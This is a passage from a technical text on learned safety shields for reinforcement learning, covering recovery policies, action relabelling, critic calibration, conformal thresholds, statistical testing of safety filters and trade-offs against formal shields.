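If the task buffer stored the action the robot carried out, it would never contain "toward" from position 1. As with the critic's false alarms, nothing would correct a wrong estimate. A task policy that overrated "toward" would keep proposing it, and the recovery policy would keep moving the robot away.

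When the record contains the proposed action, the task policy learns that proposing "toward" at position 1 usually takes the robot to position 2. In effect, it learns in a modified environment where dangerous actions have the results of recovery actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this way of recording actions relabelling. Without it, their agent rarely completed the Object Extraction task.

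"Toward" and "away" now have identical results at position 1, so the task policy is not trained to favor the safe action and may keep proposing the dangerous one indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield works, but it leaves the robot dependent on the shield.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, lists several other records that an algorithm can learn from after an override. It can store the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both. A penalty discourages the task policy from proposing dangerous actions, but someone has to choose its size. *RECREG* instead gives every rejected action a value of zero, which works only if rewards are never negative. In Object Extraction, the agent receives −1 per step until it lifts the block, so zero would be the highest possible value and the rule would encourage the task policy to propose actions that get rejected.

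Opinions differ on whether to relabel actions at all. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. Recovery RL does this for its safety critic but not for the task policy's value function. Shithil and Liu store executed actions for the task policy too, and their robot still learned to insert a USB plug. Their task policy also learns from demonstrations, which probably keeps it from repeatedly proposing actions that the shield will reject.

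The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy with soft actor-critic, which can learn from any stored transition, regardless of which policy chose the action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is designed for data produced by the policy being trained. *SafeExplorer* argues that relabelling suits soft actor-critic but biases PPO. In its experiments, recovery takes over whenever the robot leaves a preset region, regardless of the action the task policy proposes, so the outcome gives no information about that action. SafeExplorer therefore excludes recovery steps from task policy updates, but still counts their consequences when evaluating earlier actions.

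These are the average numbers of falls during training on three simulated walking robots, with ten runs each:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with recovery and relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The gap is large, but relabelling explains at most part of it. SafeExplorer also imitates recovery actions that worked and computes values for recovery steps directly. Of the variants tested, the one that skipped the recovery steps and had neither addition earned the least reward on HalfCheetah. The table also omits falls from training the recovery policy. Counting all of them against a single training run reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over plain PPO from 43-fold to twofold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. The relabelling method in the table also lacks the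 safety critic used in the published version of Recovery RL.

### Following the critic or planning with it

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The simpler one is a network that outputs an action for the current state and is trained to lower the critic's score for that action. It always gives the same action in the same state, because its designers did not want it to explore widely near danger.

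The other kind plans. It learns a dynamics model from the data and uses it to predict the results of many candidate action sequences. Each sequence has the cost

Q(s₀,a₀) + Q(s₁,a₁) + … + Q(s_H,a_H)

where s₀ is the current state, s₁ to s_H are predicted states and Q is the safety critic. In the simpler tasks, the planner samples 400 sequences, concentrates the next sample around the best 40, and does this for five rounds. It plans between 5 and 15 steps ahead, depending on the task. For camera images, the model predicts compressed representations instead of whole pictures. The sum can count the same future violation several times, so it is not a probability, but the planner only needs it to rank sequences.

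In the four navigation tasks, both kinds of recovery policy did much better than earlier methods. In the two Object Extraction tasks, only the planner beat the earlier methods by much, and the simpler policy was far behind it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for the critic's errors.

The ledge example shows how this could work. With a risk discount of 0.5 and a robot that always moves away afterwards, the correct scores at position 2 are 0.0026 for "away" and 0.026 for "toward". Suppose the critic wrongly gives "toward" a score of 0.001. A policy that follows the critic will then choose "toward". A planner that looks one step further adds the score at the next position. "Toward" leads to position 1, where even the best action scores 0.051, for a total of 0.052. "Away" leads to position 1 only one time in ten, so its expected total is about 0.008, and the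 planner correctly chooses "away".

Looking ahead helps only if the model is accurate and the critic is right at position 1. If the model wrongly predicts that "toward" leaves the robot at position 2, the estimated risk of two such moves is only 0.002, and the planner chooses them. If the critic underestimates the risk throughout a region, looking further ahead within that region does not help. The model and the critic learn from the same data, so both are likely to be inaccurate in the same places.

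Some of the planner's advantage in these experiments could also come from earlier warnings. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold separately for each kind of recovery policy. By the formula for warning times, their settings give the planner six steps of warning instead of four in Object Extraction, and eight instead of six in the version with a moving obstacle.

### The main experiment

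Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with six other methods in six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. One of the other methods ignores safety, and another subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward after a violation. Three include the critic's estimate in the task policy's objective, with a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training or lowers on a schedule. The last is the version of SQRL that penalises risk and resamples rejected actions.

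In the physical test, the surgical research arm had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. Its only view of the scene came from an overhead camera. The test included three runs of Recovery RL, along with the method that ignores safety and one of the three methods that put the critic in the objective.

To compare the methods, they used a single ratio:

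(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Both counts cover all of training, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot.

All the methods use the same algorithm for the task policy, and all but the two simplest start with the same safety critic, trained beforehand on the same data. Recovery RL's lead over the methods that share its critic must therefore come from how it uses the critic. A separate recovery policy seems to use it better than a single policy that has to balance risk against reward.

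Two details weaken this conclusion. The planning version has a dynamics model that none of the other methods has, and only that version won clearly in Object Extraction, so the experiment there does not separate the benefit of two policies from the benefit of planning. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned the discount and threshold for Recovery RL first, then reused them for the methods that share its critic. Those methods therefore used critic settings that suited Recovery RL, although their penalty weights were tuned heavily.

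The ratio is hard to interpret because agents with very different records can score the same. An agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, and so does one with 999 successes and 49 violations. A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as a robot with 500 successes and 500 violations. The ratio also keeps rising as training continues after an agent stops having accidents. With one violation, 100 successes give a ratio of about 50 and 1,000 successes give about 500, so a ratio 20 times higher does not mean 20 times fewer accidents. The ratio excludes violations staged for the offline data.

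The separate counts still mostly support Recovery RL. The earlier methods tended to complete the tasks about as often, but with many more violations. The exception was Object Extraction with a moving obstacle, where Recovery RL succeeded less often than the next best method. Somebody choosing a method for an expensive robot should look at these counts first, because the ratio weighs finished tasks against broken equipment in a way that may not match their priorities.

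### Resetting instead of recovering

The idea of a second policy that can override the task policy is older than Recovery RL. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person resetting the environment after each attempt, so they trained a reset policy to return the system to its starting state. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and discounting is ignored, this policy's value function estimates the probability of returning to that state. When the task policy proposes an action for which the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over and ends the attempt early.

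In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the agent still solved the task in about as many steps. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with higher reward, probably because the robot wasted less time in places it could not leave.

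The reset policy does not need labelled violations, since it treats anything it cannot undo as dangerous. This helps when nobody can list the dangers, but many useful actions are also irreversible. If the ledge robot cannot leave the dock, a reset policy would stop it from docking, which is its whole task. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent could finish at either of two goals, and the reset policy correctly steered it away from the one it could not return from. If that had been the only goal, the agent could not have finished. Thananjeyan and colleagues also consider full resets impractical or inefficient in many tasks. Their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that the critic rates as safe.

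### Learning to recover before the task begins

Recovery RL keeps updating its recovery policy during the task, so the task policy's environment keeps changing. The same proposed action may lead to a clumsy recovery early in training and a smooth one later, and the task buffer contains both outcomes. Freezing the safety components before the task begins, as DEA-RRL does with its critic, keeps that environment stable. Several later systems train recovery entirely in advance.

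Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, train the task policy in advance as well. In their tasks, a simulated arm moves itself or an object past an obstacle to a chosen goal. They train the recovery policy only on logged runs that entered the forbidden zone and still reached the goal, because these runs include examples of leaving it. This works because a violation in these tasks does not end the episode. If it did, as with a fall from a ledge, the data would contain no such runs.

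Averaged over four tasks with different mixtures of expert and random data, Cao and colleagues' method had the highest success rate and the lowest safety cost of the methods compared. When a robot arm had to slide an object to its goal, and the data was half expert and half random, the method succeeded 46% of the time, against 52% for GoFAR, which has no safety constraints. Its safety cost was about a quarter of GoFAR's. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the recovery policy, which struggled with a complex task where safety mattered less.

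People can demonstrate recovery directly on physical robots. Shithil and Liu had operators steer a robot arm by remote control from near-failures back to safety, then trained a recovery policy to lower the critic's risk estimate while staying close to these demonstrations. They consider it undesirable to learn recovery during the task, because the robot would have to experiment where mistakes do the most damage. Their system had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery-based method.

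*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also starts from recovery demonstrations, and freezes both the recovery policy and a world model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. A robot arm then practised pushing fragile objects, pushing past a moving obstacle and playing a simple form of football. On average, failures that needed a person to intervene fell by 73% and task performance rose by 11%. The algorithm uses executed recovery actions in PPO updates. *SafeExplorer* warns that this combination biases learning, but the bias evidently does not always ruin it. It may matter less here because the task policy is already competent when practice begins. The paper also offers a proof that correcting actions speeds up learning, but the proof assumes that safe actions are already better for the task than risky ones, which is false wherever a shortcut is dangerous.

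A recovery policy trained on demonstrations may still meet situations that no operator demonstrated. *SAC-Loco* (2025) trains a four-legged robot's recovery policy by starting it in potentially dangerous states. After training, it runs the policy from such states again and records whether the robot recovers. The critic learns from these records to predict when this particular policy will succeed or fail. Such training suits a simulator much better than a real robot, which would have to fall many times.

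### Recovery for language-model agents

A language model that acts for a user raises the same problem. Most guardrails, the safety filters for language models, check the text and block it if it looks harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that blocking is not always safe. If a model steering a car at speed refuses to answer, the car keeps going.

ReGuard is a guardrail built from a language model with one billion parameters. It learns in a simulator, using the recursion for the worst future safety margin, and uses the learned values both to detect danger and to choose a safer output. In the main test, a model reads a text description of the road and answers a multiple-choice question about steering. Acting alone, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller with direct access to the car's true position and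 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a shield over other driving models and compared it with a guardrail that only detects danger. The detector had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it raised an alarm. The cars it guarded reached their goal no more often than unguarded ones. They then combined the detector with a separately trained recovery policy that had reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove alone. This barely helped, because the detector had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash on the next step, and by then the car could no longer avoid one.

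This is good evidence for training the two parts together, or at least for fitting the critic to the recovery policy that takes over when it flags an action. ReGuard's own fit is imperfect, since it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not save the car. This means it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

The other tests provide weaker evidence. In a simulated shop, the model had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, up from five for the same model before training, but GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without this training. In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, which was also a language model. Its advice cut the failure rate from 55% to 25%, but the drop was smaller, from 68% to 57%, when the driver responded only to advice that sounded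 urgent. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so this test measured how well it persuades rather than how well it drives.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that training requires a simulator with reliable signals about harm, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. A program can simulate a shopping cart exactly, but a colleague's reaction to an email is much harder to simulate, and the agent has no obvious recovery action once it has sent the email.

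### When no fallback is safe

Some states, such as position 1 on the ledge, have no safe recovery action, and more training cannot change that. The shield has to act before the robot reaches them.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. In experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, *SafeExplorer* found that weak recovery controllers caused about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. It recommends testing how often a controller saves the robot before starting task training, and rejecting controllers that do badly.

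Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn, since in most of their tasks the critic had already raised an alarm by the time a violation occurred. However, their shields react only two to eight steps before a violation that is certain to happen. At ten decisions per second, that leaves a person less than a second, too little time to understand the situation and take control. The robot needs something safe to do while it waits. An arm over a table can usually hold still, but a drone or a car in traffic cannot simply stop. Handing over to a person therefore works best where a simple fallback already exists and the person is needed to restart the task.

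In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the robot calls for human help only after its reset policy has failed a set number of times. A higher number means fewer calls, but a robot that really is stuck spends more episodes learning nothing.

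## Testing a learned shield

To find out which part of a shield needs work, a designer needs more than a violation rate. The designer can learn more by freezing the task policy, critic, threshold and recovery policy, running them together, and recording every proposed action, its score and which policy acted. The designer can then use these records to trace each violation to a cause and compare the critic's scores with what happened.

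### Tracing each violation

If the task policy was in control when a violation happened, the critic had raised no alarm, and the violation counts against the critic. If the recovery policy was in control, the alarm came but the response failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues sorted Recovery RL's violations in this way. The table gives the share that happened with the recovery policy in control:

| Task | Simple recovery policy | Planning recovery policy |
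| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | not tested |

On the physical robot, the designer should improve the critic by recording more examples of the situations it missed or by lowering the threshold. In Object Extraction, the designer should first train the recovery policy from the states where alarms began.

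These shares can mislead because a late alarm counts against the recovery policy, which is in control by the time of the violation, even if nothing could have saved the robot. In an extreme case, the ledge robot that moves back and forth, with the Maze settings, always falls from position 1 while the recovery policy is moving it away from the ledge, so every fall counts against that policy. Yet "away" is the best action at position 1, and the mistake was to allow the step toward the ledge from position 2. Replaying recovery from a few steps before each alarm, as described earlier, helps to identify such cases.

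The shares also depend on each other. Suppose the simple recovery policy has 100 violations with a moving obstacle, 55 of them during recovery. If using a planner instead cuts those 55 to 17 and the critic still misses the other 45, the share during recovery drops to 27%. The critic now looks like the main problem, although it misses no more violations than before. Designers should compare counts as well as shares.

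A different sensor can sometimes fix either kind of failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes tests of a robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With a filter trained only on ordinary camera images, the arm left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. The filter had learned to intervene but not how to do so. Kim and colleagues then trained the filter's world model to predict thermal images too, and the new recovery policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials while still using only the ordinary camera.

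In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials. More camera recordings would probably not have fixed the problem, since the camera cannot show whether the bottle contains rice.

### Checking the scores against outcomes

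A critic is calibrated if violations occur as often as its scores imply. To check this, the designer groups test actions with similar scores and looks at what happened after each. If the scores are plain probabilities, about 10% of the actions scored 0.1 should lead to a violation.

With a risk discount, the designer should give each run the value γᵏ if a violation came after k steps, or 0 if none came, and compare the average with the critic's score. At a discount of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.1 is correct if 20% of actions with that score cause a violation after one step, or if 80% cause one after three steps. An accurate critic of the back-and-forth robot passes this check, even though every run eventually ends in a fall.

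Passing this check therefore does not mean the system is safe. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that learned safety values often do not match the real probability of staying safe, which depends on the policy and the length of time. The designer needs to measure that probability separately, for example by counting the share of runs with a violation within 50 steps.

The test must also continue each run with the policy whose outcomes the critic predicts. This is the composite policy for Recovery RL and, for DEA-RRL, the recovery policy starting right after the tested action.

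To check scores above the threshold, the designer has to make the robot carry out some rejected actions in a simulator and then let the usual policy continue. Taking only one action from each run is best, because neighbouring actions share the same outcome. Even 100 independent actions give only a rough check, since a true rate of 10% would typically produce 7 to 13 violations.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) computes over groups of equal size:

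error = sum over groups of (share of actions in the group) · |observed violation rate − average score|

This number can look good when violations are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 actions correctly score close to 0, while the other 10 score 0.2 and 8 of them lead to a violation. With ten groups of equal size, the error is only about 0.006, although the critic underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions fourfold. The scores near the threshold therefore need a separate check.

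Critics that predict a violation within a fixed number of steps are easier to check, because the test can count exactly that event. But the training method can distort their scores. Ju and colleagues, for example, put a fixed share of unsafe examples in every training batch. If only 1% of recorded states precede a failure but such states make up half of each batch, a critic that fits its batches perfectly will give a state with a true risk of 1% a score of 50%. Ju and colleagues also give less weight to failures further ahead, which lowers the scores.

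Designers can correct distorted scores with held-out data. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces scores with observed frequencies. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), such corrections consistently reduced overconfidence in predictors for three camera-controlled systems. But they cannot help a critic that rates a dangerous action as less risky than a safe one, because they keep the scores in the same order.

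### What a clean record proves

Suppose a shield completes n test episodes without a violation. If the true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

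To show a violation rate below 1 in 10,000, a designer therefore needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. At one minute each, they would take three weeks of continuous running. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes. The shield has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a violation. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

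The episodes must be independent and resemble real use. If a robot runs 300 episodes in each of 100 rooms and the main danger is an awkward room layout, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 30,000, and the limit is closer to 3%. A simulator can easily run 30,000 episodes, but the resulting limit applies only to the violation rate in the simulator.

Most published tests are far too small to support such claims. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, ran 50 trials per filter on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The car crashed or left the road in 46% of trials without a filter and in 4% with their combination of five learned filters. By their formula, the probability of a safe episode after k violations in N episodes follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.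 For 2 violations in 50 trials, this puts the 95% upper limit on the violation rate at about 12%.

### Why the result lapses after a change

A test result applies only to the system tested. Tabbara and colleagues' five filters had the same design and training settings and differed only in their random starting weights, yet their violation rates ranged from 2% to 22%. A shield with a retrained critic is therefore a new shield and needs a new test, even if the code hasn't changed.

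A stricter threshold can also invalidate the result. The filter with the 22% violation rate had the largest safety margin. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that it handed over control so early that the recovery policy encountered situations it hadn't been trained on.

Replacing the task policy can be just as disruptive. Seo and colleagues tested the same filters with two task policies in their block-pulling task, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitates 200 safe demonstrations:

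| Filter | Failures, reinforcement learning | Failures, imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 44% |
| Trained on recorded failures | 30% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 15% |

The second filter helped the first task policy but made the other less safe, so testing it with only the first would not have revealed the problem. UNISafe helped both, although with the imitating policy it left 28% of attempts unfinished. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a likely cause of such problems. When a filter's training data come mostly from its safety policy, the critic is rarely trained on the actions that a task policy would propose, such as dragging a bag along a table.

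Further training of the same task policy can also invalidate a good test result, because pursuing reward leads the policy toward the critic's mistakes. For example, suppose a warehouse has 100 shortcuts, each with a 2% risk of a crash, and the critic recognises the danger of 99. A policy that tries shortcuts at random gets past the shield once in 100 attempts and crashes once in 5,000. With training, it learns that 99 of the shortcuts lead only to a recovery manoeuvre and that the last one saves time, so it takes that one every time. It then crashes in 2% of attempts, 100 times as often as before, although the critic has not changed. Crashes also reduce the reward, but at 2% the time saved may well outweigh them.

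One safeguard is to limit how far the policy may move from the tested one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps how much more likely the new policy may make any outcome, using data from the old policy to set the cap. The cap has to apply to whole episodes, because a policy that makes each action at most 5% more likely can make a particular 50-step episode more than 11 times as likely. The method's guarantee holds on average over the situations in the data, so a change in the environment may require a new calibration.

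A broader safeguard is to test the shield with several task policies and report the worst result. The test should include the final policy, versions from earlier in training, and a policy trained without any safety measures. In simulation, it should add deliberately reckless policies, such as one that heads for the nearest obstacle and one rewarded for causing violations the critic fails to flag. In the ledge example, testing only a policy that always moves away would miss the danger of moving back and forth.

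A learned shield also needs testing in difficult conditions. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compares six filters for simulated humanoid robots under crowding, sensor noise and delayed readings. It finds that results from normal conditions do not fully predict how the filters behave in these harder ones.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold from held-out data so that the rate of a particular error stays below a chosen level. It works with any critic, but an inaccurate one will produce a very cautious threshold.

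Kim and colleagues applied it to the rice-pouring robot. They recorded 50 spills and the risk score the model had predicted for each. They wanted the shield to let through at most 12% of spills. For 50 examples and this target, the standard rule is to set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score and let through only actions that score below it. The 50 scores divide the scale into 51 gaps, and a new spill is equally likely to land in any of them. Six gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of letting the new spill through is 6/51, or 11.8%.

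They calibrated the camera-only model and the model with touch separately, then ran 50 new trials of each with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Model | Threshold | Spills with a full bottle | Harmless pours allowed with an empty bottle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both models came close to the target. The camera-only model gave many spills such low scores that only a very strict threshold could catch them, and that threshold also blocked most harmless pours. Calibration made the weaker model about as safe as the other, but much less useful.

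The 12% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 50 examples, the true rate for a particular threshold will often be four or five percentage points higher or lower. The 12% is also a share of dangerous actions, so the violation rate in use depends on how often the task policy proposes them. Very low error rates require many recorded accidents. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 unsafe examples under the formula from Mootz and colleagues given earlier.

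The method assumes the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Kim and colleagues' test fits this assumption fairly well, because they used the same task policy throughout and stopped each trial at the first override. In continuous use, the robot would keep going after an override and could reach situations that never occurred in the calibration runs.

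The threshold can break the assumption because it changes what the robot does. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The filter's model has the effect of the controls backwards, so commands meant to move away from danger move toward it. The calibration policy happens to steer the other way, so all its runs are safe, but the model error measured in them is large. The filter responds to this error with a larger safety margin, which makes it steer harder toward danger and causes a violation. The paper's method instead changes the policy in limited steps, allows for a bounded increase in model error at each step, and collects new calibration data after each change.

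Another approach is to adjust the threshold during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with the update rule that Cao and Bansal apply to their radius, so the shield becomes stricter after the critic has been too optimistic. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car spent 287 steps in states the learned critic rated unsafe when it had no shield, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with an adaptive one set to a 10% error rate. These figures do not count collisions. The average number of goals reached per run also fell, from 5.9 without a shield to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

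The adaptive guarantee also covers only the long-run average. With a target of 10%, a starting value equal to the target and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the proven limit on the average error rate is about 12% after 1,000 steps but 48% after 50. Such a limit gives little protection to a robot that can fall within two steps.

Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose when to switch policies, but they acknowledge that the new switching rule may break exchangeability. They therefore freeze the finished system, run it on fresh episodes, and evaluate those episodes with the Beta formula above.

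## What is lost relative to a formal shield

Designers who replace a formal shield with a learned one give up several kinds of protection, although formal shields do not always provide them in full. A formal shield's proof also covers unrecorded runs and agents not yet built, while a test of a learned shield covers only one system under conditions like those of the test.

### Protection from the first step

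Engineers compute a formal shield before the agent acts, so it works as well in the first episode as in the last. A critic that starts without examples of failure is less reliable in early episodes, so agents trained with the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues still failed early in training.

Pretraining narrows the gap, but Recovery RL's critic is useful at the start of the task only because it was trained on hundreds of violations staged beforehand. A formal shield can also involve earlier violations if the transition probabilities are unknown. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) guarantees safety once its shield, ProbShield, is ready, but notes that violations can still happen while the information needed to compute it is being gathered. Avoiding those violations too requires a policy already known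 to stay safe even when it sometimes acts at random. A fair comparison of learned and formal shields therefore counts violations before the task as well as during it.

### Every behaviour the model allows

Thirty thousand clean test episodes put a limit on the average violation rate, but they provide little evidence about a rare sequence of events that never occurred in them. A proof covers every sequence the model allows. On the ledge, a critic can miss the risk at position 1 if its log contains no fall, while a formal shield still accounts for that risk because the model includes a 10% chance of slipping.

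The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the 10% slip probability in its model. Suppose worn wheels have raised the chance of a slip to 0.2. If the robot always moves away, the equations for its risk become x₂ = 0.2·x₁ and x₁ = 0.2 + 0.8·x₂, which give x₁ ≈ 0.238 and x₂ ≈ 0.048. A shield with a total budget of 0.12 still uses the old model, calculates a risk of 0.110 for one trip toward the ledge, and allows it. The robot then falls in about 24% of such trips, about twice the limit. The proof is correct for the modeled robot, but the real one slips more often. A critic trained on recent runs could estimate the risk more accurately.

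### Any task policy

A formal shield is computed without using the task policy. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function of the history and the agent's current choice, so the same shield has to work for every agent. A learned shield, however, can stop protecting the agent when the task policy changes or trains further. If a formal shield's model is correct, its risk table has no errors for a policy to exploit.

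However, a correct risk table is not enough if the shield only limits the risk of each action. Such a shield can permit every move of the robot that goes back and forth on the ledge, even as the risk adds up. To cover every task policy, a shield has to forbid all risk or control the total risk.

Controlling the total risk for every policy heavily restricts the agent. Heck and colleagues construct a pessimistic shield by assuming that the agent does the worst possible thing in every situation that could have arisen but did not. This shield keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a shield forbidding all risk would permit. They construct an optimistic shield by assuming the safest behaviour in those situations. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it does not guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

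They also describe a compromise that uses a log of the choices agents have tried to make. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. For each logged choice, the algorithm calculates how risky the worst allowed policy would be if the shield also permitted that choice. It adds the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The resulting shield is safe for every policy and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but it can require a large log.

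### Assumptions that someone can check

Engineers write down everything that determines a formal shield. In one example, Pranger and Könighofer compute the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and set the threshold at 0.05. A reviewer can read the model, ask whether a slip probability of 0.1 is realistic on a wet floor, and change the number. A critic's weights contain no such number. The reviewer can inspect the critic's training data and labels, but not how the network will extrapolate from them.

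Few people can do this kind of review. Pranger and Könighofer note that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack the expertise to write these models, and checking one presumably takes similar skills. The user must also supply a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If the function picks the wrong state, the shield looks up the wrong risk. For a robot that works from camera images, this function would probably be a neural network, so the proof would depend on a learned component that it does not cover.

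A model can also be readable and too cautious, like the worst-case model of the ledge that blocks every action at the start. *RECREG* observes that safety abstractions are often pessimistic in this way, which in practice limits classical shields to known environments or simple rules. The original shields were guaranteed to interfere minimally, but only relative to their model. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes the assumptions behind that guarantee as quite restrictive. It adds that later work has mostly relaxed them or turned to simpler problems where they hold.

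### Rules about history

A formal shield can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as the water tank's three-second rule, because it includes an automaton that tracks past events. A critic that receives only the water level and the valve's position can receive the same input whether the valve opened one second ago or ten, and it then has to estimate the same risk for both.

This loss is avoidable, because a critic can use an automaton too. *RECREG* adds the automaton's state to the critic's input, so the critic can learn the risk of breaking such a rule from data. But this gives the critic more to learn, because an automaton with 22 states, as in one of the paper's gridworld tests, multiplies the number of states by 22.

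Because the automaton is known, the algorithm can work out what each observed move would have meant in all 22 automaton states and learn from every case. Without this technique, the critic in the gridworld test learned slowly and the agent had a low safety probability. Someone still has to write the rule and detect the events it mentions, which is part of the work a learned shield was meant to avoid.

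### One recovery scheme, with and without a model

To measure a model's value, an experiment must change only the source of the shield's risk estimates. *RECREG* comes close to this. In all its versions, the shield permits the task policy's action if the risk of a violation is low enough, assuming the recovery policy takes over on the next step. The known-model version calculates this risk from the true transition probabilities, and the estimated-model version calculates it from probabilities estimated by counting observed transitions. The learned-critic version estimates the risk directly from experience, without building a model.

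All three rely on the same theorem about risk budgets. Let ε be the violation probability the designer allows over a whole episode, and let ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … be the risk limits for each step. The theorem assumes that the recovery policy's own risk from the start is below ε, that the limits add up to at most ε, and that the shield checks each action correctly. Under these assumptions, the total probability of a violation is at most ε, whatever the task policy does.

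The proof splits the risk at the last step t on which the task policy acted. The shield permitted that action because the risk from then on, with the recovery policy in control, was below εₜ. The risk before step t is at most the sum of the earlier limits, so the total risk is at most ε.

This argument omits the risk that the recovery policy takes before step t. Suppose the ledge robot starts at position 1, the task policy always proposes "toward", and ε is 0.12. The recovery policy's risk from position 1 is 0.110, so the theorem's condition on the starting state holds. Let the limit be 0.115 on the second step and nearly zero on all others.

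On the first step, the recovery policy moves the robot away, with a 10% chance of a fall. If the robot reaches position 2, the shield permits one step toward the ledge, because the risk of that step, 0.110, is below 0.115. The recovery policy controls the robot from then on. The total probability of a fall is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.110, or about 0.199, well above the promised 0.12.

A slightly weaker bound does hold:

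violation probability ≤ recovery policy's risk from the start + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

This follows from matching each violation with the last task-policy action before it. If that action came at step t, only the recovery policy acted in between, so such violations have a total probability below εₜ. Violations with no earlier task-policy action have a total probability of at most the recovery policy's starting risk. For the robot above, the bound is about 0.225. A designer can keep the total within ε by subtracting the starting risk from the budget and dividing the rest among the steps. The running balance described earlier doesn't need this correction, because it also counts the steps that the recovery policy takes.

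### The price of estimating the model

The theorem assumes that the shield knows the risk of each action. In the estimated-model version, errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over the steps that the shield looks ahead. To keep the error in the final risk below e over a horizon of H steps, *RECREG* requires each estimated transition distribution to be accurate to within e/H. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the required number of visits to every state-action pair grows in proportion to

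(H/e)²

For a horizon of 30 steps and an error of 0.01, this is 9 million visits to every state-action pair. The full formula multiplies this figure by the number of states and a logarithmic term. The result also assumes that any action whose long-run risk is too high already shows this within the horizon.

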